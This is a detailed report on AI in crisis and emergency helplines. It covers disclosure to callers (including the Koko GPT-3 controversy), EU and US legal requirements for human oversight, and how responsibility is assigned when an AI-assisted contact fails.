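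Of the clients who asked, 250 (21.5 percent) said they preferred a human, ten had mixed feelings, and two wanted AI. For 895 others, the conversation gave no clear sign of their attitude. Among the 262 whose attitude was clear, 95 percent preferred a human. That figure would probably be lower among all clients, because these clients were suspicious enough to ask.

In almost half the cases, nothing the counsellor had done clearly prompted the question. In the rest, the most common triggers were unanswered questions and repetitive or impersonal replies. A counsellor who is handling several chats or working through standard safety questions may well write like this. However, the human raters who checked the model's work often disagreed about the triggers, so the findings about triggers are uncertain.

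What counsellors said next seems to have mattered:

| Client's reaction | Counsellor gave reassurance (975) | Counsellor avoided the question (182) |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 54.8% | 0% |
| Moved on | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| Kept pressing | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| Ended the conversation | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| Became hostile | 1.0% | 4.4% |

Avoiding the question may not have caused all of the large difference in how many people left. In 133 of the 182 cases where the counsellor avoided the question, the model also recorded that the counsellor had failed to answer the client's questions. Some of those clients may already have been frustrated. In other cases, the unanswered question may have been the one about AI, so the model would have counted the same lapse twice.

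The reassurance "this is not ai!" was also easy to give because it was true, but a counsellor who had just sent an AI draft could not honestly give it.

### What Koko told its users

For a few days in October 2022, Koko, a non-profit that connects people who want emotional support with volunteers, let its volunteers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, volunteers could edit, send or reject each draft, so the AI worked at the level of approval.

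The first-hand account is *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, a Twitter thread by Koko co-founder Rob Morris from January 2023. Koko had used AI drafts in about 30,000 messages. Morris wrote that people rated these messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. The thread caused controversy because he also wrote, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

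Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress and that those people felt cheated when they found out. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, reported that Koko had not informed them first. Morris denied this, telling Gizmodo that Koko had explained the feature when users joined and that each assisted message carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He also said that he had used "people" to mean himself and his team. NowThis News' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023) says he meant the volunteers who sent the messages.

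On either version, Koko did not measure what happened when recipients learned about the AI. If every assisted message carried the label, recipients could see it when they gave those high ratings. The test therefore provides no evidence that disclosure cancels the benefit of a well-written reply, even though the tweet appears to say it does. The test is also not good evidence that the drafts helped. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that Morris had no official data to share. Volunteers also chose when to use a draft, so the assisted replies may have gone to easier posts.

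It is also doubtful that recipients understood the label, which did not explain what the bot had done. Koko's users typed their problems to a bot, which forwarded each problem to a volunteer, so some may have thought the bot had only delivered the reply. Koko promised "real people who truly get you" in the introduction to its server on Discord, a messaging app. A person approved each message, but the bot might have written all of it.

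Critics also objected that no ethics board had reviewed the test. Morris argued that it would be exempt from research consent rules because he did not plan to publish the results. But recipients have an interest in knowing who wrote a message whether or not the results are published. In *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns*, the ethicist Art Caplan called it "somewhat murky" whether clients had known and consented, and said the test was highly unethical if they had not.

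### Why disclosure is hardest when a human is speaking

A service can tell callers in one sentence at the start if software will handle the whole conversation. Callers have no way of noticing software that only analyses recordings afterwards, but a public notice is enough to inform them, provided the service publishes one. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without disclosing it, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

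Disclosure is harder when AI advises the counsellor or drafts messages for her approval. If a texter asks "Am I talking to a person?", she can truthfully say yes, but he may want to know more than that. She may have written one message herself, sent the AI's next draft unchanged and rewritten the one after that. When the AI only gives advice, even she may not know how much it influenced her. A risk score may have led her to choose this texter over another, or a prompt may have reminded her of a question she would have asked anyway.

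There is a reasonable case for not telling callers when a counsellor uses AI. Counsellors have long used standard questions and supervisors' suggestions without telling callers, and a draft becomes the counsellor's own message once she reads it and sends it. Mentioning AI might also scare away people who assume, as many of the Australians did, that it means no human is there.

But callers seem to care more about where sympathy comes from than about where a safety question comes from. Shout's volunteers said texters value somebody giving up their time to listen. Morris similarly wrote that a reply generated in three seconds "feels cheap somehow", however elegant it is. If callers come for a person's time and attention, AI-written sympathy changes what they receive, and a line that advertises human conversation has a particularly weak excuse for hiding the use of AI. The argument is much weaker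 when the software has translated an address or reminded the counsellor to ask about pills.

A short notice before the conversation seems better than telling people about AI only when they ask or labelling each assisted message. It could read, "A trained counsellor reads and sends every message. Software sometimes suggests wording." In the Indian study, answering only when asked would have informed 1.5 percent of clients. Labels would not show how much the counsellor had changed the suggested wording, and a distressed person might start studying them. Some people will skip the notice, but a counsellor can repeat it truthfully if they ask later.

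Nobody seems to have tested whether such an answer reassures people as well as a flat denial does. A crisis line could find out by randomly showing clients one of several accurate notices, then comparing how many stay and how they feel afterwards.

An emergency line can't read a notice about AI aloud on every call, because that would take about five seconds when someone may need urgent help. A public notice is more sensible, along with an honest answer to anyone who asks.

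### Knowing, refusing and reaching a person

A service might owe its callers three things: knowledge that it uses AI, the option to refuse it, and access to a person. It can provide one without the others. The system Westcomm tried in Massachusetts transfers anyone who asks for a person, but the police officers and firefighters who rang during the trial did not realise they were talking to software, so they had no reason to ask.

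What each would involve depends on the autonomy level:

| Level | Knowing | Refusing | Reaching a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-contact review | A public notice | The line leaves the contact out of the analysis | The caller has already had one |
| Advice | A notice, and an honest answer on request | The counsellor turns off suggestions; leaving a ranked queue is harder | The caller gets one, though a ranking may delay it |
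| Approval | A notice, and an honest answer on request | The counsellor writes her own replies | The caller is already talking to one |
| Supervised autonomy | A statement at the start | The caller joins the queue for a human | The person watching takes over, or transfers the contact |
| Unsupervised autonomy | A statement at the start | The caller joins the queue for a human | Depends on the handover and on who is free |

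Helplines can most easily let callers refuse AI when a counsellor approves its output before it is used. Some counsellors in India already stop using the copilot when a client asks about AI. This may slow them down, but the client keeps the same counsellor.

Letting people refuse a ranked queue is much harder. If a crisis line put those who refused in order of arrival, a suicidal person might wait behind others who were in less danger. If it put them at the front, everyone would have a reason to refuse. A line could justify making the ranking compulsory, but would then have a stronger duty to tell people about it and to check how long those with low scores wait.

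On an emergency line, the caller is often not the patient. A passer-by who finds a stranger unconscious should probably not be able to refuse a cardiac arrest alert on the stranger's behalf, because the alert may help the dispatcher recognise what is wrong. There is a stronger case for letting callers opt out of a voice agent, because they may know something that the software has failed to process.

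That option helps little if nobody is free, and New Orleans's AI answers only when all call-takers are busy. On a crisis line at night, the wait for a counsellor could be hours. If a line can't connect callers at once, it can at least tell them how long the wait will be, so they can decide whether to stay or try another service.

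## What human oversight does the law require?

As of December 2026, hardly any law in force requires a human to supervise AI on a helpline. The European Union has detailed oversight rules for systems that sort emergency calls, but they do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, Illinois restricts AI in therapy, and California and New York regulate companion chatbots, but all three laws fit helplines poorly. The 988 network's standards do more to keep humans answering its calls, although they never mention AI.

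### Which helpline systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(d) covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to send police, firefighters or an ambulance, or to decide who gets them first.

A tool's risk classification depends on its task, and leaving the decision to a human does not change it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a tool as high-risk if it listens to a call and helps the call taker recognise a life-threatening emergency, as Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts do. A tool that only warns staff that a waiting call looks urgent is also high-risk. The scores that Swedish dispatchers used to choose between waiting patients would presumably count too, since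 they help set the order of dispatch.

The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* place software that only transcribes calls outside point 5(d), even if it picks out keywords. But a police system that extracts keywords to judge urgency is high-risk. If a transcript shows the words "not breathing" in red, the software has given no score, but it has drawn the call taker's attention to the words most likely to settle her decision. A regulator could treat this as classification even if the vendor calls it transcription.

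A tool that drafts a counsellor's replies also seems to fall outside point 5(d) if it plays no part in judging urgency, although a bad draft could do serious harm.

After-contact review can also be high-risk, because point 4(b) covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers. The draft guidelines apply this point whether or not the result affects anyone's pay. It would cover software that scores a counsellor's calls for her supervisor, but not software that points out possible mistakes only to the counsellor. The rule refers to "work-related" relationships, so it is unclear whether it protects the unpaid volunteers on many crisis lines.

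### The exemption for narrow tasks

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. Under Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, it must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
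- It only prepares for an assessment.

One of the Commission's examples is a tool that shows a commander at the scene each casualty's location and temperature, without ranking the casualties. Another is software that summarises a welfare interview for the official who decides on the claim. That tool qualifies because the official was present and can check the summary. The same reasoning would not apply to a voice agent that writes a handover note, because the dispatcher who receives the note did not hear the caller's first answers.

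The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or behaviour. A suicide-risk score attached to a texter's phone number appears to fit that definition, so a vendor would struggle to claim the exemption by arguing that the score only prepares for the counsellor's decision.

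Vendors judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and nobody has to approve it before the system goes into use. Vendors must document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the documents to a national authority on request. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the registration duty but reduced the information that vendors must enter.

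### Does a crisis line fall under the emergency entry?

The Act does not define an emergency call. The Commission's draft draws on EU telecoms law, which describes an emergency communication as one between a user and a public safety answering point to get help from the emergency services. It can be a call, a text message or a video message. An answering point is the place that first receives such communications, under the responsibility of a public authority or a state-recognised private organisation.

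On that reading, point 5(d) does not cover a crisis line that only offers conversation, because its callers want somebody to talk to and, in most cases, the state has not designated it as an answering point.

However, the draft also lists a "mental health crisis triage chatbot" as high-risk if it judges the severity and urgency of people's chats with "emergency mental health services". The Commission's reasons are that such a chatbot directs the response, may misclassify people and performs the first triage. The draft does not explain which services count as emergency mental health services.

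The purpose of the rule supports including crisis lines, since a suicidal person whom software wrongly ranks as low-risk is in the same danger whether or not the line can send an ambulance. But the wording refers to emergency calls and first response services, which supports leaving many crisis lines out. The entry most plausibly covers AI triage on a line whose staff can request an ambulance, as 988 counsellors do, but not on a listening service that never sends anyone. This is a prediction, because the law is not settled. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July 2026 as the closing date for comments on the draft, and even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

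Point 1(c) of Annex III also classes AI as high-risk if it infers emotions from biometric data, which includes the voice. Software that detects distress from a caller's tone would therefore be high-risk on any helpline, but that point would not cover software that detects distress from typed words.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

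- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires much more than a human in the loop, and it addresses the difference between presence and control that Methnani and colleagues describe. A dispatcher who had to follow every cardiac arrest alert would lack a power she should have under Article 14. The proposal to impose this rule on Copenhagen's dispatchers would therefore face a legal obstacle as well as a practical one.

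Other parts are harder to apply on a helpline. When the software raises no alert, the dispatcher has no output to override. Stopping a ranking model is easy because the queue can return to order of arrival, but stopping a voice agent that is handling 30 calls is safe only if people can take them over. Article 14 does not specify how many contacts one person may oversee, the minimum time for checking an output, or the share of errors that overseers must catch.

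The duty on automation bias is especially weak because it requires only that people be able to stay aware of the bias. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered doctors' scores despite their AI training. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act, by focusing on vendors, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. On a helpline, managers control much of that context, including how many conversations a counsellor handles at once and how fast she has to reply.

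The Act is more specific about software that identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no equivalent rule for emergency calls. Requiring two confirmations would delay help during a cardiac arrest, but a helpline could reasonably require them before software moved a texter's conversation to a low-priority queue.

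Article 14 requires human oversight that matches the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and that is effective while the system is in use. It does not expressly ban unsupervised autonomy, but a service that let software classify emergency calls all night and reviewed the recordings in the morning would find it hard to meet this standard. A supervisor watching 40 live calls on a screen is a more debatable case, because she can stop the system but cannot follow most of the conversations.

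### What the helpline itself must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use high-risk systems. A helpline that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the vendor's instructions and monitor the system. If the helpline has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities.

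"Authority" and "support" could be the most useful words in the article. A supervisor lacks authority if her manager reprimands her for taking callers away from the AI, and arguably lacks support if she has to watch 20 conversations alone. But the article gives no figures, so a helpline could nominally meet the requirement with a training certificate and a line in a job description.

Helplines must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control those logs. To prove that its oversight was real, a helpline may also have to record who was supervising the system.

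Before employers start using a high-risk system at work, they must inform staff and their representatives. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it if it isn't.

Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. This duty covers advice that only the dispatcher sees, so it goes further than telling callers that they are talking to a machine. The article does not specify when or how to inform people, so it is unclear whether a public notice would be enough for emergency calls.

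### What applies now and what comes later

The EU postponed most of these duties in 2026, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the main dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 6, 14 and 26.

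| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most AI that infers workers' emotions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including disclosure under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including those that sort emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |

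AI systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A crisis charity that is not a public authority might therefore run an old ranking model indefinitely, although replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change.

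Article 50 already applies (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). It requires vendors to design AI that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. An exception for systems that detect crime does not cover systems the public uses to report it, so a police line's voice agent must still identify itself as AI. When a counsellor approves and sends an AI draft, however, the client is dealing with the counsellor, so Article 50 probably gives the client no right to know that AI wrote the message. Vendors must mark AI-generated text in a form that computers can detect, but this would not inform a person texting the helpline.

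An organisation that uses AI to infer callers' emotions from their voices must tell those callers that it does so. Using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices is illegal except for medical or safety reasons, so a quality-review tool may score what a counsellor said but generally not whether she sounded irritated.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, may matter more than the AI Act until December 2027. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it. Leaving a suicidal person at the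 back of a queue could well count as a significant effect, so a helpline can't assume Article 22 doesn't apply just because a counsellor sees the score before taking the conversation.

The general duty to train staff weakened in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they only have to take measures that support this.

### What American states require

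Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy in the state, and they may use AI only for administrative tasks and for supporting work such as keeping notes. If AI records or transcribes a session, the client must first consent in writing. A professional may not let AI do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
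- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Crisis counselling may not count as therapy under this law. The definition covers services that "improve an individual's mental health", which seems broad enough to include it. But many crisis counsellors have no licence, so that reading would make their work illegal even without AI, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended. If crisis counselling is not therapy, the ban may not apply to an AI that provides it either, as long as nobody advertises the service as therapy.

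The law also exempts religious counselling, self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and peer support, which it defines as help from people with lived experience of mental illness or of recovery from addiction. Only some crisis volunteers fit that definition, and software does not because it has no lived experience.

The Illinois law applies most strongly when a licensed professional works on a crisis line and treats the conversation as therapy. She could not use an AI suicide-risk score if a court regarded it as detecting a mental state, even though the score only advises her. She could lawfully use an AI-drafted treatment plan once she approved it. It is unclear whether she could use AI-drafted replies, because the permitted kinds of support exclude therapeutic communication, but a draft reaches the client only through her. Illinois therefore restricts some AI tools that only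 give advice more tightly than some that produce work for a professional to approve.

California and New York regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users they are talking to AI, though California's general rule applies only where a reasonable person might be misled.

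Helplines mostly fall outside these definitions. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. New York's covers systems that simulate a continuing relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A chatbot that handles a single crisis call and retains nothing about the caller would probably not qualify, though it might if it kept information about regular callers and checked on them the next day.

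These laws affect helplines mainly by sending people to them. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, report a suggestion that chatbots could act as "gatekeepers", who ask people about suicide and direct them to help. California and New York require roughly the second part of that role, directing people to help. Their referral rules make sense because a crisis line can offer something that the chatbot cannot, but neither law requires a human to answer the crisis line, so a user could be referred from one chatbot to another.

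None of the three laws governs how 911 centres answer calls. State 911 laws deal mostly with funding, routing and staff training, and legislators wrote most of them before voice agents existed. Counties, cities and regional boards therefore make most decisions about how much autonomy to give AI, as they did in Arlington and at Westcomm.

### Sector rules

Centres in the 988 network agree by contract to follow the 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers*. They may not forward 988 calls to a third party, let untrained staff answer or triage contacts, or use an automated attendant that makes callers press a key to reach staff. Counsellors must pass the required training before handling conversations independently.

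A voice agent that starts talking straight away doesn't make callers press a key, and the rule about untrained people refers to staff, so a vendor could argue that no clause forbids its product. The better reading is that the standards assume a trained person will answer. A centre that connected callers to a vendor's AI might also be forwarding calls to a third party. The network could settle the question by adding a sentence about AI.

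Under the rule on managing demand, centres may not adopt capacity strategies that "triage based on risk". Taken literally, this bars a 988 centre from ranking waiting texters by risk as Crisis Text Line does, whether software or a supervisor sets the order. Centres also may not multitask in ways that disrupt a crisis conversation, which limits how far they can use time saved by AI drafts to give counsellors more simultaneous chats.

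Text centres must use either the network's shared platform or a state platform that they set up with Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that administers 988. This probably leaves a centre little freedom to add its own ranking or drafting software, and Vibrant's decisions about AI probably matter more than any single centre's.

Emergency centres have looser guidance. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA), which writes voluntary standards for 911, recommends answering 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds. A centre that misses this target may be short of staff, but the target does not measure whether software would sort its calls safely. In *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, NENA's European counterpart, EENA, tells emergency services that they will have to review some of their practices to comply with the AI Act. EENA presents the Act as a framework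 for keeping control over AI. The post is general advice and creates no duties of its own.

### The rules at each autonomy level

The table is based on the cases where each set of rules is most likely to apply. The EU case is a system that sorts emergency calls or scores staff, from December 2027 onward. The Illinois case is a licensed professional whose crisis work counts as therapy.

| Level | EU AI Act | Illinois | 988 standards | What the human's role leaves open |
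|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-contact review | High-risk if it scores staff for managers | Notes allowed, with consent if AI records or transcribes | Centres must monitor contacts; no rule on AI scoring | How many AI scores a supervisor must check |
| Advice | High-risk; staff must be able to disregard it | No detection of emotions or mental states | No triage by risk to manage capacity | How staff can catch an emergency that raised no alert |
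| Approval | High-risk if it proposes a priority or dispatch | Professional must review and approve recommendations | No rule on drafts | How long a reviewer needs, and what she must read |
| Supervised autonomy | High-risk; staff must be able to intervene and stop it | No therapeutic communication by AI | Trained staff answer; no express rule on AI | How many contacts one person may watch |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Hard to reconcile with effective oversight during use | Same ban | Same position | Whether an on-call manager counts as oversight |

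Illinois's approval rule has the widest gap. It specifies the reviewer's licence but not what information or how much time she must have, so a professional who accepts a plan after two seconds has arguably "approved" it. The 988 standards have a similar gap, since they require counsellors to pass training but do not mention preparation for working with AI. Article 14 comes closest to describing a capable overseer, but it mainly binds the vendor, who does not decide how many people are on shift.

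Technical standards could supply the missing figures, for example by specifying how to test whether an overseer notices errors at a given workload. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that support the Act's high-risk rules. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

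## Who is accountable when a contact goes badly?

The counsellor or dispatcher closest to a failed contact is the easiest person to blame, but often had less power to prevent the failure than the managers who set the workload or the developers who set the software's alert threshold. American law protects many emergency lines and volunteer counsellors from ordinary negligence claims. Lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users may eventually settle what AI developers are legally responsible for, but the main group of cases is still at an early stage.

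### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a counsellor's computer freezes, and a suicidal texter waits ten minutes for a reply, gives up and harms himself. The computer fault helped cause the harm. The counsellor is answerable for the delay, meaning the helpline can ask her to explain it, and a good explanation may end the matter. She deserves blame only if she did something wrong without an excuse, such as ignoring earlier warnings about the computer. Legal liability is a separate matter, because a court may order the helpline to pay compensation even if nobody there deserves blame.

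*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) draws similar distinctions. It also separates the duty to explain oneself to other people from a public body's duty to explain itself to citizens, and adds "active responsibility", the duty to prevent harm. AI can undermine one of these and leave the others intact. For example, a county might compensate a family whose son died waiting, yet be unable to tell them why its software put him fortieth in the queue.

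Helplines also differ in whom they must answer to. Methnani and colleagues list courts, professional bodies, elected representatives, independent auditors and the public. A county's 911 centre may have to answer to all of them. A crisis charity usually has no elected overseers, and many of its volunteers don't belong to a profession that could discipline them, so its accountability depends more on courts, funders and public opinion.

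### Can a machine leave nobody responsible?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning during use may behave in ways that neither could predict, and blaming either would then be unjust. Matthias concludes that society faces harms for which nobody is responsible, because it will not give up such machines.

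He rejects the idea of having an expert check every output, because people use these machines where no expert is available. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas. A crisis line that runs a chatbot at night because it has no counsellors would be in the same position.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an objection from Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an agreed standard of care, which AI lacks, and that leaving engineers to decide what is feasible would let them judge their own conduct.

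Helplines can also avoid much of the problem by using models that don't change during use, so that staff can test the same version they will use with callers. Nobody can predict which texters such a model will miss, but staff can know roughly how many. Crisis Text Line reported that its ranking model missed about one in seven people at severe imminent risk. Matthias thinks such a statistic doesn't help assign responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee against any particular error. That seems right for the counsellor on shift but wrong for a manager who knows the miss rate and provides no other way of finding those people, since she has chosen to accept the misses and can be asked to explain why.

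### The wrong person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different failure, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps. But the operators had wrong information because the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in one tank, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that started the accident. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed after its speed sensors froze, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives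 the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed. A helpline that counted a handover as successful once the dispatcher's phone rang would likewise put the blame for any later failure on the dispatcher.

Elish's argument applies even when the operator is at fault, as long as the operator's share of the blame is larger than their share of the control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down, possibly at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's own emergency braking did not work while that software was driving.

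Operators don't always get the blame. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the courts concentrated on the manufacturer, partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault and partly because investigators had months to find it before the story became public. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) also cites research by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility across the humans and AI involved. The danger of operators taking the blame is probably greatest in the first days after a well-publicised death, when a helpline knows who was on shift but hasn't yet examined its software.

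### What would count as control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for human control, developed for the debate on autonomous weapons. One of them, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the human reasons and the facts that matter in the situation. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Crisis Text Line's early keyword list failed in a similar way when it responded to the word "suicidal" in messages from people who said they were not.

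"Tracing" requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a supervisor who agrees to oversee a voice agent should first find out whether she can take over a call in time, and the designers should make that easy to find out.

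Critics find these conditions too vague to apply. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that lawyers still disagree about what the concept means. On a crisis line, the texter may want privacy, the counsellor may want to send help and the manager may want a shorter queue, and the theory does not rank their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and also that a system under meaningful human control could pursue bad goals. The conditions are still of some use, because a helpline must decide whose reasons come first before it can claim that its software follows them.

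The two philosophers would not accept a helpline that satisfied tracing only on paper, by naming one manager as responsible. They argue that giving military commanders a formal duty achieves little if they lack the training to understand a weapon or don't see its actions as their own.

### One missed message at five levels

In a hypothetical case, a man texts a crisis line at 11.40 p.m. to say that a neighbour has agreed to take his dog and that everything will be settled by midnight. He does not mention suicide, but a trained counsellor should ask about it, because giving away a pet and setting a deadline can both be warning signs. Nobody asks, and he attempts suicide soon after midnight. The software rates the conversation as low risk at every level of autonomy.

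| Level | Counsellor | Supervisor | Line | Developer | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-contact review | Saw the message and could have asked | Could have helped if consulted | Could have trained her better or given her fewer chats | Could not have prevented it, since the software ran at 3 a.m. | The conversation and her risk assessment |
| Advice | Saw the message and a low score, and could have asked | Saw only the score | Could have tested how low scores affect staff | Could have tested the model on indirect messages | The score, and when it appeared |
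| Approval | Saw the message and a draft, and could have rewritten it | Could see how many chats she had open | Could have allowed more time per reply | Could have made the tool suggest the missing question | The draft, the message sent and the seconds between them |
| Supervised autonomy | Not involved | Could have opened the chat, but her screen marked it green | Could have given her fewer chats to watch | Could have designed a display that showed more than a colour | What her screen showed and which chats she opened |
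| Unsupervised autonomy | Not involved | Not on duty | Could have kept a person on shift | Could have disclosed or fixed the weakness | Test results, and who approved the launch |

The counsellor's responsibility is clearest when software is used only to review contacts afterwards, because no software influenced her during the conversation. She may still have an excuse if she was handling three conversations at once.

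At the level of advice, a low score makes it harder to assign responsibility. The score may have reassured the counsellor, or she may have missed the hint by herself, and the log of one conversation can't show which. Steigerwald and colleagues write that counsellors who use such tools keep the ultimate clinical responsibility, but warn that the AI may influence their judgement in ways nobody can trace. If so, it is hard to see how the counsellor could fairly bear all the blame. The helpline could test for this influence by hiding the score in a random sample of conversations. If counsellors asked about suicide in 90 percent of the conversations with hidden scores but in only 75 percent of similar conversations where they saw a low score, the score would be discouraging them from asking, and the helpline would be accountable for continuing to show it.

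Under supervised autonomy, the supervisor had the power to prevent the harm but was not alerted that she needed to intervene. If she was checking 20 chats for 30 seconds each, she might not have reached this one until 11.50. Even then, a green label would have given her a reason to move on.

When the chatbot works unsupervised, everyone who could have prevented the harm did their work weeks or months earlier. Steigerwald and colleagues argue that liability rules should cover foreseeable failures, including unrecognised crises and false reassurance. This failure was foreseeable, since tests published in 2026 had found that chatbots struggle when risk is subtle. An investigator who read only the transcript would see that the chatbot misunderstood the man, but not who decided to let it talk to him without supervision.

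### Is the person who approves a message responsible for it?

In the approval version, the counsellor is answerable for the message because she sent it, and the helpline can reasonably ask her why. Whether she deserves blame depends on the time, information and authority she had.

Suppose the man's message and the draft reply total 100 words, which take about 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the log shows that she sent the draft after five seconds, she cannot have read both. This looks careless, but she may have had three chats open and a target of answering each within a minute. If reading and correcting a draft takes 40 seconds, checking three takes two minutes, so she could not have met the target without skipping some of the checking. Her manager would then share the blame, and perhaps deserve most of it.

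She also needs information about how the drafts tend to fail. This draft was kind and sensible, and she could see what it lacked only by comparing it with the man's message. If the vendor's tests had found that drafts often omit the question about suicide when a texter only hints at it, and nobody had told her, she had less reason to look for that omission. She must also have the authority to reject a draft, take longer or consult a supervisor without a penalty, which she doesn't have in practice if her manager ranks staff by speed.

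*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that military operators often have to decide quickly and without a full picture. Getting that picture would take a long time, which is why their organisations use AI. Crisis lines that buy a drafting tool to save time face the same difficulty.

It seems fairer to ask a counsellor to explain every message she approves, and to blame her only for errors she had a real chance to catch, than to blame her for every error. There is a case for the stricter rule, since doctors answer for every prescription they sign, which makes them careful and gives patients somebody to turn to. But a volunteer with a suicidal texter waiting cannot put a message aside until she has checked it, as a doctor usually can with a prescription. Some blame may also come from earlier choices, such as a counsellor's failure to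 tell anyone when she had known for weeks that she was approving drafts unread, or her manager's failure to change anything after she reported it.

### When the alert was right and the dispatcher ignored it

Dispatchers in Copenhagen failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests despite correct alerts. In an inquiry into one of these calls, the log would show that a warning appeared on the screen and the dispatcher did not act on it, which would make the dispatcher look at fault.

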